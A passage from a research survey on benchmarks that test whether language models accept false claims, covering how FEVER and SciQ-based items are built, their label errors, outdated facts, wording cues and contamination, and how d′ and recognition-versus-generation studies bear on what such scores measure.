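FalseCite's template is clumsier than these methods but more reliable, because it copies the question and the distractor in full and so cannot lose the answer or change a verb. A reasonable compromise for getting natural sentences would be to automatically turn one distractor from each of about 1,000 questions into a statement, then have a person check every statement against its source. This would produce fewer claims than FalseCite has, but each would come from a different question and its wording would have been checked.

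### Joining true and false claims

Kletz, Mitrović and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, put two FEVER claims into each sentence to test whether small language models can find the false part. They first asked GPT-4o-mini to merge each pair of claims into fluent prose, but it often changed them. For example, one claim said that the television series *Princess Agents* "is based on work by 7 golden-age science fiction authors", but the merged sentence said that it "is said to draw inspiration from" the works of seven such authors. The new wording is vaguer and harder to call false, so FEVER's label no longer clearly applies.

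Kletz and colleagues then gave the model ten true and ten false claims and let it choose a pair that went together. The model often just joined two unrelated claims with a phrase like "even though". They finally used "while" in every sentence and had a small model decide whether the second claim should keep its capital letter. The resulting set, Lucifer-A, has 1,000 sentences, each containing one true and one false claim. A typical sentence combines a false claim about visitor numbers at the Taj Mahal with a true one about who produced the film *Reds*. The sentences are unnatural, but the claims keep their original wording and labels.

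For a second set, Lucifer-M, one researcher wrote 100 sentences by hand and another checked them. Each sentence combines two claims, with 25 sentences for each combination of true and false. Kletz and colleagues say hallucination datasets typically lack sentences with two true claims. The handwritten sentences are more natural, but the rewriting sometimes changed whether a claim was true. For example, FEVER's true claims that the Eagles broke up in 1980 and that Mao Zedong died in 1976 became a sentence saying that the Eagles broke up in 1976, the year Mao died. Another sentence turned a true claim that most Albanians are Sunni Muslim into a false claim that Sunni Muslims are a minority in Albania. The labels for such sentences depend on the writer's judgement rather than on FEVER's annotators.

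The order of the claims may also affect the results. Mistral-7B, one of the five models tested, handled both claims correctly in 68% of the Lucifer-M sentences that put the true claim first, but in only 32% of those that put the false claim first. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's output showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, with 24% correct when the true claim came first and 44% when the false one did. Each percentage covers only 25 sentences, and the two groups contain different facts, so the sentences themselves may account for some of the difference.

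### Having a model write the falsehoods

A researcher can have a language model write false answers instead of reusing false claims. Chen, Song and colleagues (2023) did this in *FactCHD* to test how well models detect errors in a response to a question. To make the errors look realistic, they first collected answers from several open models and marked the hallucinations by hand. They then used these answers as a standard for the style of the generated ones.

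Chen and colleagues then gave ChatGPT established facts and told it to write a question with either a correct or an incorrect response. They took simple facts from FEVER and similar datasets about climate, health and science. For harder items, they used databases that store facts as links between entities, following chains of links to build questions that combine several facts, such as whether the Alps or the Pyrenees are higher. They revised their instructions to ChatGPT, aiming for at least 95% of trial items to resemble the realistic examples.

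A program removed 2,374 items that were too similar to others. The same step would have caught any repeated claims in FalseCite. Groups of three annotators then voted on each item, which led to the removal of another 823. The finished dataset has 51,383 training items and 6,960 test items, balanced between correct and incorrect responses. Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss kappa of 0.858 for the annotators, but they calculated it on the test items left after the removals, so it probably overstates agreement on the items as ChatGPT first wrote them.

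FactCHD's incorrect responses resemble chatbot output in form more closely than FEVER's single sentences do. But ChatGPT wrote them on request, and errors a model produces on request may differ from those it makes when answering normally. The model under test also judges another model's answer, so the test measures whether it can detect errors, not whether a user's false statement can mislead it.

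For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) took highly rated questions and the top-rated human-written answer to each from r/AskScience, a moderated science forum on Reddit. Filtering by length left 10,282 pairs. They then used Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, to insert errors in two ways.

To make a negation, the model picked out the factual sentences in an answer, negated each one and chose the most plausible result, as Wang and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint. In one answer, a "very small chance" that DNA gets copied incorrectly became "no chance". To make an entity swap, the model chose a technical term that did not appear in the question and replaced it throughout the answer, such as changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". A second program filtered out replacements that meant the same as the original term. Both methods resemble FEVER's mutations, but they place the error inside a longer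 answer and leave the rest unchanged, so each false answer has a true counterpart with almost the same wording.

Wang and colleagues had three annotators review each altered answer and kept it only if at least two considered it valid. A valid answer had to be coherent, relevant to the question and factually wrong, with the altered words correctly marked. In a batch of 400, only 58% of the negations and 57% of the entity swaps passed. The final dataset has 1,001 items, 527 with negations and 474 with swaps.

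The failures include incoherent text and badly marked changes, so they don't show that over 40% of the altered answers were still true. The rate also doesn't apply directly to FalseCite, because its FEVER claims came from human annotators and had already been labelled. The SciQ claims are more comparable, because a program assembled them and Mao and colleagues describe no later human check.

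## Are the claims really false, and does their wording give them away?

The score on a false-claim test is easy to interpret only if every claim is false and a model needs to know the facts to reject it. Neither condition fully holds for FEVER or SciQ. Some of their labels are wrong or debatable, some facts have changed since 2017, and some false claims contain phrases that suggest they are false. Models may also have seen the claims during training, because both datasets have been public for years.

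### Wrong and disputable labels

If a "false" claim is actually true, a model that accepts it is right, but the test counts a mistake. How much this matters depends on the model:

observed acceptance rate = (1 − e)f + et

Here e is the share of test claims that are actually true, f is the rate at which the model accepts claims that really are false, and t is the rate at which it accepts true ones. Suppose e is 1.8%, the share of wrong labels in FEVER's small original check, and t is 98%. A weak model that accepts 30% of the false claims scores 31.2%, so the label errors hardly matter. A strong model that accepts 2% of them scores 3.7%, and nearly half of its apparent mistakes are true claims it was right to accept.

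Few researchers have rechecked FEVER's labels since its release. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*. They used GPT-4 with web search to check FEVER claims, and two experts read its reasoning in 100 cases where its answer contradicted the label. The experts agreed that the reasoning was valid in 38 cases and invalid in 34, and reached no agreed verdict in the other 28. In one case the claim was "Vietnam is a place", and GPT-4's explanation was that Vietnam is not just a place but a country. This is pedantic and the claim is still true, so valid reasoning does not always mean that the label is wrong.

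GPT-4 with web search scored 88.6% on FEVER by F1, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. If about 11% of its answers contradicted the label and 38% of those had valid reasoning, a careful reader could reasonably dispute roughly 4% of FEVER's labels. Thibault and colleagues do not say how many of the disputed claims were labeled false, which is what matters for a false-only set.

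Results for REFUTED labels were better in the recheck that followed FEVER's 2018 competition, in which only three labels other than NOT ENOUGH INFO needed changing among 618 claims. Thorne and colleagues favoured claims that many of the competing programs had got wrong, where bad labels are likely to be most common. But like FEVER's original checks, the recheck compared the claims only with Wikipedia.

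Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined similar datasets more thoroughly in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They took 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, including HoVer but not FEVER. Each item pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every item, and at least one disagreed with the human label on about 40% of them. Model judges then discarded the disagreements in which the disagreeing model's explanation was incomplete, illogical or unfaithful to the document, which left 344 items for people to read.

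Two of the researchers read each of these items, spending about four minutes on each on average. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749 items) and 159 items too ambiguous to label (9.1%). The models were wrong about the other 68. One ambiguous item depended on whether "Red Devils" means Manchester United, which the document did not explain. Nobody rechecked the items on which all four models agreed with the human label, so any errors that the models and the annotators shared remain in the data.

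Most of the problems were in the "unsupported" labels. Corrections and removals reduced the number of items with that label from 869 to 693 and raised the number of supported items from 872 to 897. FEVER's REFUTED labels are probably more reliable, because they require a contradiction, whereas an unsupported statement may be one that the document never mentions. After Seo and colleagues cleaned the data, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth among nine models.

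Other audits give similar or higher figures. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates label error rates of 6% to 21% in the datasets it examines. *MERMAID* (2026) presents a fact-checking system and reports a human review of cases from three datasets where the system contradicted the label. Reviewers left 12.3% to 15.9% of these cases undecided, often because the claim left out a time frame or a definition. FEVER's short, single-fact claims should have this problem less often than longer statements.

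Machine-generated claims can be much worse. In *Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language* (2023), one annotator compared samples of them with samples from a version of FEVER. The generated claims were faulty about twice as often, and almost a third of the well-formed ones marked REFUTED had the wrong label.

No comparable recheck of SciQ's distractors appears to exist, and relabelling them would not always be enough. In the question about the least dangerous radioactive decay, the answer depends on whether the source is inside or outside the body, so neither "true" nor "false" is a good label for the "gamma decay" claim. The question needs to include the words "outside the body", which would make all three distractors false.

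Seo and colleagues' screening method would be practical for a new test. If models flagged the same proportion of claims, each reader would have to check about 200 out of 1,000, which would take roughly 13 hours. The disagreements in which a model is most confident should be checked first. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* reports that when a language model was more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the human label was wrong over two thirds of the time. The screening models should not then be scored on the test, because the cleaned labels may favour them. Seo and colleagues left their four screening models out of the ranking for this reason.

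### Facts that have changed since 2017

A correct label can also become wrong. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until she won the tournament in July 2019. In a set of only false claims, the problem arises when a false claim becomes true. The claim that Halep had won Wimbledon was false in June 2017 but is true now, so a model that correctly accepts it today would be marked wrong.

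Thibault and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a dataset about COVID-19. In September 2020, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP rated as false a claim that the label on Lysol disinfectant mentioned tests against the new coronavirus. The manufacturer later sold a product that had passed such tests. GPT-4 called the claim true, which counted as an error in the dataset.

False claims can become true later only if they are about things that can still change. The claim that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998 will stay false because it is about a past event. So will a REFUTED claim that someone "has yet to" do something, because the person has already done it. Even claims about things that can change seldom become true, because events would have to produce the particular wrong detail that the annotator chose. For example, *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), which presents a method for correcting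 false claims, uses the FEVER claim "LinkedIn is based in Spain". This would become true only if LinkedIn moved to Spain.

True claims go out of date more easily than false ones, since any change in the fact can make them false. This matters to researchers who add SUPPORTED claims for comparison or use a stored correction to judge a model's answer. *Mask-to-Correct+* also includes the claim that there are "currently 417 Mormon members as of 2017", with 15,882,417 as the stored correction. The claim will stay false because it includes its own date, but a model that replies with this year's membership would not match the correction.

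No published study appears to have measured how many of FEVER's claims are now out of date, but GPT-4's results suggest a rough upper limit. Its training data ran years past 2017, yet without web search it still had an F1 score of 89.2% against FEVER's labels. If it knew about most of the facts that had changed, at most about a tenth of the claims have outdated labels. The share is probably far smaller, because that tenth also includes GPT-4's own mistakes and labels that were wrong from the start.

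Some claims have no fixed answer even on a single day. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) built a dataset from questions people had typed into a search engine, described in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, and later renamed it AmbiFC. For 15% of the claims, annotators found one section of a Wikipedia article that supported the claim and another that refuted it. Usually the answer depended on place or time. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States. FEVER's annotators had to name the subject of each claim, which prevents some of this ambiguity, but they did not have to give a date.

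Rechecking the claims is better than adding "in June 2017" to each one, which would change the task by requiring the model to recall what was true at a particular time. FEVER records the sentences behind each REFUTED label, so a program can look for those sentences in today's Wikipedia and flag the claims whose evidence has changed or disappeared. A person would then need to read only the flagged claims.

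### Phrases that predict the label

FEVER's annotators often negated claims with "not", which left a pattern that a program can learn. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to label FEVER claims without any evidence. It labeled 61.7% of the development claims correctly. Guessing would give 33.3%, because the three labels are equally common there. NSMN, the leading program in the 2018 competition, scored only eight points higher with the evidence.

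A program can do well without evidence if it learned the facts in training or if a claim's wording gives the label away. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and could have learned the facts there, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with InferSent, an older and simpler program. One version started with word meanings learned from a large body of text. The other started with random numbers instead, so it could learn only from the FEVER claims and labels used to train it. The first version was right 57.3% of the time and the second 54.1%, so most of the advantage over guessing came from patterns in the claims.

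To find the phrases responsible, they ranked pairs of neighbouring words by local mutual information, or LMI:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is a word pair and l is a label. The term p(w, l) is the proportion of all word-pair occurrences in the dataset that are w in a claim labeled l. The term p(l | w) is the proportion of w's occurrences that are in claims labeled l, and p(l) is the label's overall proportion. The logarithm is large when w is a strong sign of l, and multiplying by p(w, l) keeps very rare pairs from dominating the list.

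For "did not" and REFUTED, p(l | w) is 0.83 in the training portion. REFUTED claims make up about 20.5% of that portion, so the ratio of p(l | w) to p(l) is roughly 4.05 and its natural logarithm is 1.40. Schuster and colleagues report an LMI of 0.001478, which implies that p(w, l) is about 0.00106. About one in every 950 word pairs in the training claims is therefore a "did not" in a REFUTED claim.

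These are the ten highest-ranked pairs for REFUTED, with LMI in millionths. Some small words are missing, so "incapable being" stands for "incapable of being".

| Word pair | LMI, training | Share REFUTED, training | LMI, development | Share REFUTED, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 1,038 | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 743 | 96% |
| does not | 680 | 78% | 243 | 68% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 679 | 97% |
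| failed to | 613 | 88% | 220 | 96% |
| only ever | 526 | 86% | 350 | 82% |
| incapable being | 511 | 89% | 732 | 96% |
| to be | 438 | 50% | 454 | 65% |
| unable to | 369 | 88% | 346 | 95% |
| not have | 352 | 78% | 211 | 92% |

Most of these cues are negations or substitutes for them. Annotators were told to avoid a bare "not", which seems to have led them to phrases such as "failed to" and "incapable of being". Those phrases predict the label even more reliably than "did not". Schuster and colleagues estimate that wording cues may affect 34.3% of the REFUTED claims in the development set, 32.8% of the SUPPORTED claims and 16.2% of the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. The cues for SUPPORTED include "at least" and "person who".

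A quick check for suspicious keywords can miss all this. Thibault and colleagues trained a program to predict labels from the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, and on FEVER it did no better than random guessing. But they had first removed stop words, very common words that text-analysis software often discards, and most lists of these include "did" and "not".

### The symmetric test set

To find out how much fact-checking programs relied on cues, Schuster and colleagues built a test in which the cues are useless. They took a real claim with its evidence, then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that reverse the facts. Each claim appears with both pieces of evidence, as in this example about the basketball player Magic Johnson:

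| Claim | Real evidence: he played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Invented evidence: he played for the Giants and no other team |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | REFUTED | SUPPORTED |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | SUPPORTED | REFUTED |

Each claim appears twice, once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a program that ignores the evidence gets exactly half the answers right. The set has 956 pairs of claims and evidence, made from 239 original pairs. As a check, two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time.

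NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on FEVER's SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims to 58.7% on the symmetric set. BERT, this time with evidence, fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Cues in the wording are the most likely reason, but the invented evidence may also have contributed, because a program that has learned from Wikipedia that Johnson played for the Lakers has to rely on the invented evidence instead to get two of the four answers right.

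Later work confirms that claims' wording gives strong cues when only the SUPPORTED and REFUTED labels remain. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on FEVER claims alone. It labelled 79.09% of them correctly, compared with 92.24% when also given the evidence. Guessing would give 50% if the two labels were equally common in this test, as they are in FEVER's development portion.

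The wording of claims in the AmbiFC fact-checking dataset gives away much less than the wording in FEVER. Workers wrote the AmbiFC claims by turning real search questions into statements. They were told to keep as many of the original words as possible and were not asked to make true statements false. On the supported and refuted claims, a BERT model without evidence was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 68.6% for always choosing the more common label. The wording and the model's own knowledge together therefore added only about three points, whereas they added about 29 for RoBERTa on FEVER. The difference between the models is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

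Further training or a change in training can make a program rely less on cues. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT with more weight on claims whose label differs from the one their cue usually goes with. This raised its score on the symmetric set from 58.3% to 61.6% and lowered its score on FEVER from 86.2% to 84.6%. Thorne and Vlachos gave a trained BERT model further training on about 700 symmetric examples. Its accuracy on their version of the symmetric test rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, while its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.9% to 78.8%. Both methods change the program, but a researcher running a hallucination test has to use models as they are and can change only the claims.

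### Cues in a test without evidence

In a fact-checking test, a cue in a claim's wording lets the program judge the claim without using the evidence. Most hallucination tests supply no evidence, so the model is supposed to answer from the claim alone. In these tests, a cue is a problem when it lets the model reject a false claim without knowing the relevant fact.

A language model that has never trained on FEVER can't have learned that claims containing "did not" are usually REFUTED there, but it could pick up the pattern from worked examples in the prompt, such as the sixteen that *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* provides. Even without examples, the wording of some claims suggests that they are false. In one REFUTED claim, Stanley Williams, who co-founded a Los Angeles street gang, "stayed in Cuba his whole life". A model with no information about him might still label such a sweeping statement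 false. "Only ever" and "incapable of being" are unusual in factual writing, and a model may associate them with trick questions.

Claims like these probably lower the acceptance rate. For example, if 34.3% of the claims in a test contain a cue, and a model accepts 5% of those and 30% of the others, which are worded like ordinary statements, its overall rate is 21.4%. The 5% and 30% are invented, and nobody appears to have published the real figures for current models. Mao and colleagues could get them from FalseCite without new tests, since its FEVER claims keep the annotators' wording. They would only need to report separate rates for claims with and without the phrases in the table.

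Awkward negations can also make a claim harder to label. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model tested had the right evidence and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then gave the verdict "supported". This is a single case, and the wording may not have caused the error, but it is a reason to measure how cue phrases affect each model instead of assuming that they always help.

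The symmetric set balances the cues only because of its invented evidence, so it does not solve the problem for tests without evidence. Without that evidence, "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" is false and "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" is true, so "did not" predicts falsehood again. The test needs true claims that contain the same phrases, such as "Magic Johnson did not play for the Boston Celtics". A model that rejects every negative sentence would get this one wrong. A set of only false claims cannot include it, so its scores cannot show whether a model rejects negative claims from habit or from knowledge.

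SciQ's cues are different. FalseCite uses its SciQ template only for false claims. Adding true claims in the same template would remove that cue, but the distractors may still look wrong. For a question about what makes global winds blow diagonally, the correct answer is the Coriolis effect, and the distractors include "muon effect" and "tropical effect". Neither is an established explanation of wind direction, and a model could reject both because the terms are unfamiliar. Welbl and colleagues tested five programs on SciQ, but all of them were given the question, so the results do not show how often the answer can be guessed from the options alone.

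### Have models seen the claims before?

SciQ has been public since 2017 and FEVER since 2018, so the web text that developers use to train language models may include their items. Researchers call a test contaminated when its items appear in a model's training data. A score on a contaminated test may reflect memory of the items and be a poor measure of how the model handles new ones.

The test is contaminated if the training data included the test items themselves, such as the Backstreet Boys claim with "1998" in it or the SciQ question with its list of distractors, and especially if the label or answer key came with them. Knowing the same facts from ordinary sources is not contamination. A model that rejects the Backstreet Boys claim because it learned from Wikipedia that the band formed in 1993 is passing the test as intended. So is a model that learned about alpha decay from a free online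 textbook, even if the SciQ question was based on that textbook.

No published study appears to have directly measured whether language models were trained on the FEVER or SciQ test items. The evidence is firmer for encoders, programs that turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare passages. Pavlíček and colleagues warn that the fact-checking datasets used to train encoders may include the test items, so they used a version of one encoder whose supervised training leaves out FEVER. Chatbot developers rarely publish a full list of their training data, and Thibault and colleagues say only that a substantial proportion of the claims in their datasets could be in it.

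Their results for GPT-4 fit either explanation. Web search did not help it on FEVER, where its F1 score was 89.2% without search and 88.6% with it. On HoVer, search raised the score from 61.7% to 68.8%. GPT-4 evidently had little need to look up the facts tested in FEVER. But this would probably be true of any model trained thoroughly on Wikipedia, because FEVER's claims are about single facts from the opening sections of well-known pages.

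The false details in the claims can help distinguish a model that has learned the facts from one that has memorised the dataset. Wikipedia does not list 1998 as the year the Backstreet Boys formed, so a model is unlikely to have learned that date there. A researcher could ask a model to complete "The Backstreet Boys formed in". A model that has learned the correct date will write 1993, and one that has memorised the dataset may write 1998. A single match could be an accident, but frequent matches across hundreds of claims, well above the rate for equally plausible wrong details, would be strong evidence of contamination. For SciQ, the researcher could supply a question and its correct answer and check whether the model produces "zeta decay" among the wrong options.

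Another method is to write new falsehoods about the same facts, for example by replacing the wrong year 1998 with another that is just as plausible. A model that relies on knowledge should reject the published and new claims about equally often. If it does much better on the published claims, those claims were probably in its training data.

Contamination could make a model more or less likely to reject a false claim. FEVER's files list each claim with its label, and a model that has learned the two together should reject the false claims more easily. If the training data contained a false claim without its label, as might happen if someone copied the claims into another document, the model could become more likely to repeat it. Newly written claims avoid both problems until they are made public. FEVER's reserved portion can't replace them, because its labels are still unpublished and a researcher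 needs them to pick out the false claims.

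## What does a true-or-false verdict measure?

The score on a verdict test is usually the percentage of the model's chosen labels or options that match the answer key. This score measures how well the model recognises errors that someone else wrote and may reveal little about the errors the model would write itself.

### Labels, options and guesses

Some researchers use all three of FEVER's labels. *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (Kumar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) used them to test GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 on 500 claims. The NOT ENOUGH INFO label suits a program that searches Wikipedia, but it poorly suits a model that answers from memory, because it depends on what Wikipedia left out in June 2017. For example, a model may well call "Shakira is Canadian" refuted, and it would lose the point because the expected label is NOT ENOUGH INFO.

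Researchers can avoid this by dropping the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims and offering only "true" and "false". The model then has no "don't know" option, so it must guess when it lacks the relevant information, and about half of those guesses will be right.

The rest of the prompt also affects the score. Kumar and colleagues report their best FEVER accuracy, about 90%, for a method they call self-verification, in which a model checks its own answer using a prompt that includes the correct answer from the dataset. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes without help.

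With SciQ, the researcher can ask the model to name one of the four options. If the model doesn't follow instructions reliably, the researcher can instead compute the probability it assigns to each option and take the most probable one. Either way, the model only has to find the best of the four. It might choose "alpha decay" over "gamma decay" here and still accept "gamma decay" when a false-claim test presents it alone.

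Guessing also makes scores from the two formats hard to compare. A common correction estimates the share of items that the model knew:

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

Here p is the accuracy and g is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1/2 for two labels and 1/4 for four options. An accuracy of 66% would mean that a model knew about 32% of a set of two-label FEVER claims, or about 55% of a set of SciQ questions. The 87.8% accuracy of people who answered SciQ questions with web access becomes about 84%. The formula assumes that anyone who doesn't know the answer guesses at random, but people and models can often rule out an option or two, so the correction is rough.

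### Poly-FEVER's results in eleven languages

*Poly-FEVER* combines FEVER with Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, and SciFact, a set of claims from biomedical research. Zhang and colleagues removed the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, leaving 77,973 labeled true or false. They then used Google's service to translate the English claims into ten other languages, including Mandarin, Arabic, Tamil and Amharic, at a cost of $2,644.

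The claims are the same in every language, so differences in subject matter cannot explain why a model does better in one language than in another. Translation errors can cause such a gap, because a mistranslated verb or name may turn a false claim into a true one without changing its label. Zhang and colleagues had bilingual team members review some of the claims and used an automatic method to rate the translations of a 5% sample.

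They tested ChatGPT 3.5, three sizes of Llama 2 and the smallest Llama 3.1, all of them far behind current models. These are their accuracies in five of the languages:

| Model | English | Mandarin | Arabic | Tamil | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 65.89% | 58.25% | 45.48% | 55.67% | 47.53% |
| Llama 2 7B | 63.35% | 58.29% | 50.55% | 49.54% | 43.42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.27% | 59.88% | 54.97% | 50.86% | 48.64% |
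| Llama 2 70B | 64.56% | 38.75% | 32.97% | 19.47% | 26.34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.43% | 54.51% | 49.33% | 53.18% | 48.37% |

The figures for ChatGPT and Llama 2 match those that Zhang and colleagues list for the FEVER claims alone, so these figures probably leave out the other two datasets. In English, these four models did better on the climate and biomedical claims, with accuracies of about 71% to 78%.

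Random guessing would give 50%, and many of the results outside English are close to that. Llama 2 70B scored 19.47% in Tamil. A lack of knowledge can't explain a score so far below chance. Perhaps the model heavily favoured the less common label, or many of its responses contained no usable verdict.

Badly formatted replies can sharply lower a model's score. *HALU-J* (Wang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) required models to reply in a fixed format that software could read, and counted unreadable replies as wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 3% on FEVER, which the paper attributes to formatting. On a related test, GPT-4-Turbo rated Llama's explanations above those of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

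The English results are also hard to interpret. Llama 2 70B has ten times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B, but its accuracy was only 1.2 points higher. The larger model may have known little more about these subjects, or both models may have usually answered "true", in which case their accuracy would mostly reflect the share of true claims in the test. In FEVER's training portion, 73% of the claims labelled either SUPPORTED or REFUTED are SUPPORTED. In a test with that mix, a model that answered "true" every time would beat all five models in the table.

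Zhang and colleagues don't report the mix of labels or separate accuracies for true and false claims, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Another result suggests that the score reflects more than knowledge. When they gave ChatGPT the likely topic of each claim and five Wikipedia passages about it, its accuracy in English fell from 65.89% to 60.5%.

### Why a test needs true claims

Suppose model A rejects 90% of false claims and 40% of true ones, while model B rejects 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. A would rank first on a set that contains only false claims, such as FalseCite, but much of its apparent skill would come from a tendency to reject claims whether or not they are true.

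Psychologists have the same problem in hearing tests. Someone who claims to hear a tone every time will never miss one, however poor their hearing. To separate ability from habit, psychologists use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

For a verdict test, H is the share of false claims the model rejects, and F is the share of true claims it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal distribution (a bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1.

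The calculation treats the model as if it scored each claim by how doubtful it seems and rejected every claim above a cut-off. The scores for true claims and for false claims each form a bell curve, and d′ is the distance between the middles of the two curves. Lowering the cut-off makes the model reject more false claims and more true ones, but d′ stays the same. A d′ of 0 means that the model rejects true claims as often as false ones.

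For model A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is about 1.5. For model B, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected | 90% | 80% |
| True claims rejected | 40% | 5% |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of each | 75% | 87.5% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Someone who cares only about catching falsehoods might still prefer A, because it catches more of them. But B could be made stricter, for example by prompting it to reject anything doubtful. If B's d′ stayed at 2.5 and its cut-off moved until it rejected 90% of false claims, it would reject only about 11% of true ones. A also rejects 90% of false claims, but it rejects 40% of true ones.

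The position of the cut-off can also be reported as a number:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The value of c is negative when a model leans towards rejecting claims and positive when it leans towards accepting them. Researchers call this tendency response bias. Model A has a c of about −0.5 and model B about 0.4. A change in the prompt could easily affect response bias, and so might change a model's score on a false-only set even if the model is no better at telling true from false.

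In a test with 500 true and 500 false claims, the 95% margin of error for d′ would be about 0.2 for either model, much less than the difference between their scores. If a model rejects every false claim, d′ can't be calculated, because z(1) is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of rejected claims and 1 to the total before computing each share. d′ also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true, so it is best to publish H and F along with it.

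Researchers can also remove most of the bias by showing a true and a false version of the same claim together and having the model choose the true one. Under the same assumptions, the model chooses correctly with this probability:

P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. Model A would be right about 86% of the time and model B about 96%. SciQ's four-option format has the same advantage, because a general tendency to reject claims doesn't favour one option over another.

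### Does recognising an error predict what a model writes?

Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, compared the two abilities directly. Their test, FACTOR, pairs a passage from a source such as Wikipedia with four versions of the next sentence. One version is the original, and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote the other three by adding errors. In one example, it changed the year a man named Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu from 1985 to 1987.

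The model being tested doesn't state a choice. Software computes how probable the model finds each version and takes the one with the highest value of:

log p(c | t) / |c|

Here t is the passage, c is a version of the next sentence and |c| is its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Dividing by length avoids penalizing long sentences, since each extra token lowers the total probability. The researchers checked a sample of the Wikipedia items by hand and found that 97.6% of the versions meant to be false were false.

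On the 2,994 Wikipedia items, Meta's 66-billion-parameter model, OPT-66B, chose the original sentence 57.7% of the time. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, chose it 53.5% of the time, compared with the 25% that random guessing would give.

Muhlgay and colleagues then gave both models the passage and the start of the next sentence, up to the point where the true version and one false version differ, and had them continue writing. In an example where the false version has Donne declining the post, the model would continue from "After completing his term, he". People judged whether the result stated the fact correctly, contradicted it or didn't mention it.

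For each model, the researchers used 100 pairs in which it had found the true version more probable and 100 in which it had found the false one more probable. They collected three continuations for each, or 1,200 in total, and discarded 14.5% of the samples for faults such as bad formatting. Of the rest, 59.5% of GPT-J's continuations and 54.3% of OPT-66B's didn't mention the fact. These are the shares of correct statements among those that did:

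| | GPT-J 6B | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|
| Model had preferred the true version | 30.0% | 46.6% |
| Model had preferred the false version | 10.5% | 4.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by how common each case is | 24.8% | 38.8% |

The weighted figures imply that GPT-J gave a higher probability to the true version in about 73% of all pairs, and OPT-66B in about 81%. Both models were therefore much better at picking the true version than at writing the fact themselves. This is expected, because a pair contains only one wrong answer, while a model that writes freely can produce any wrong year or job title. For example, a model may give the correct year, 1985, a higher probability than 1987 but give 1983 a higher probability than both.

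However, when a model had preferred the false version of a fact, it rarely wrote that fact correctly. Failing the recognition test was therefore strong evidence that the model would get the fact wrong in its own text, but passing was only weak evidence that it would get the fact right.

OPT-66B also scored higher than GPT-J on both tests, by about 4 points on FACTOR and 14 points in free text, although GPT-J had slightly better perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. But this comparison involves only two models, from 2021 and 2022, and neither had the conversational training that chatbots now receive, so the gap between recognising true statements and writing them may be quite different in a current model.

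In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues give a more recent, mathematical reason to expect a link. They take a model that has only learned to predict text and use its probabilities to classify statements as valid or erroneous, where half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Under idealised conditions, they prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its misclassification rate, so a model that classifies poorly also writes poorly. The result sets no upper limit on the writing errors of a model that classifies well, which fits what Muhlgay and colleagues found.

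### Hallucination detectors tested on FEVER

A hallucination detector is a program that judges whether text contains a hallucination. Developers need text with known errors to test it, and FEVER is convenient because its claims are already labeled. A detector tested on FEVER judges claims written by annotators instead of a model's output.

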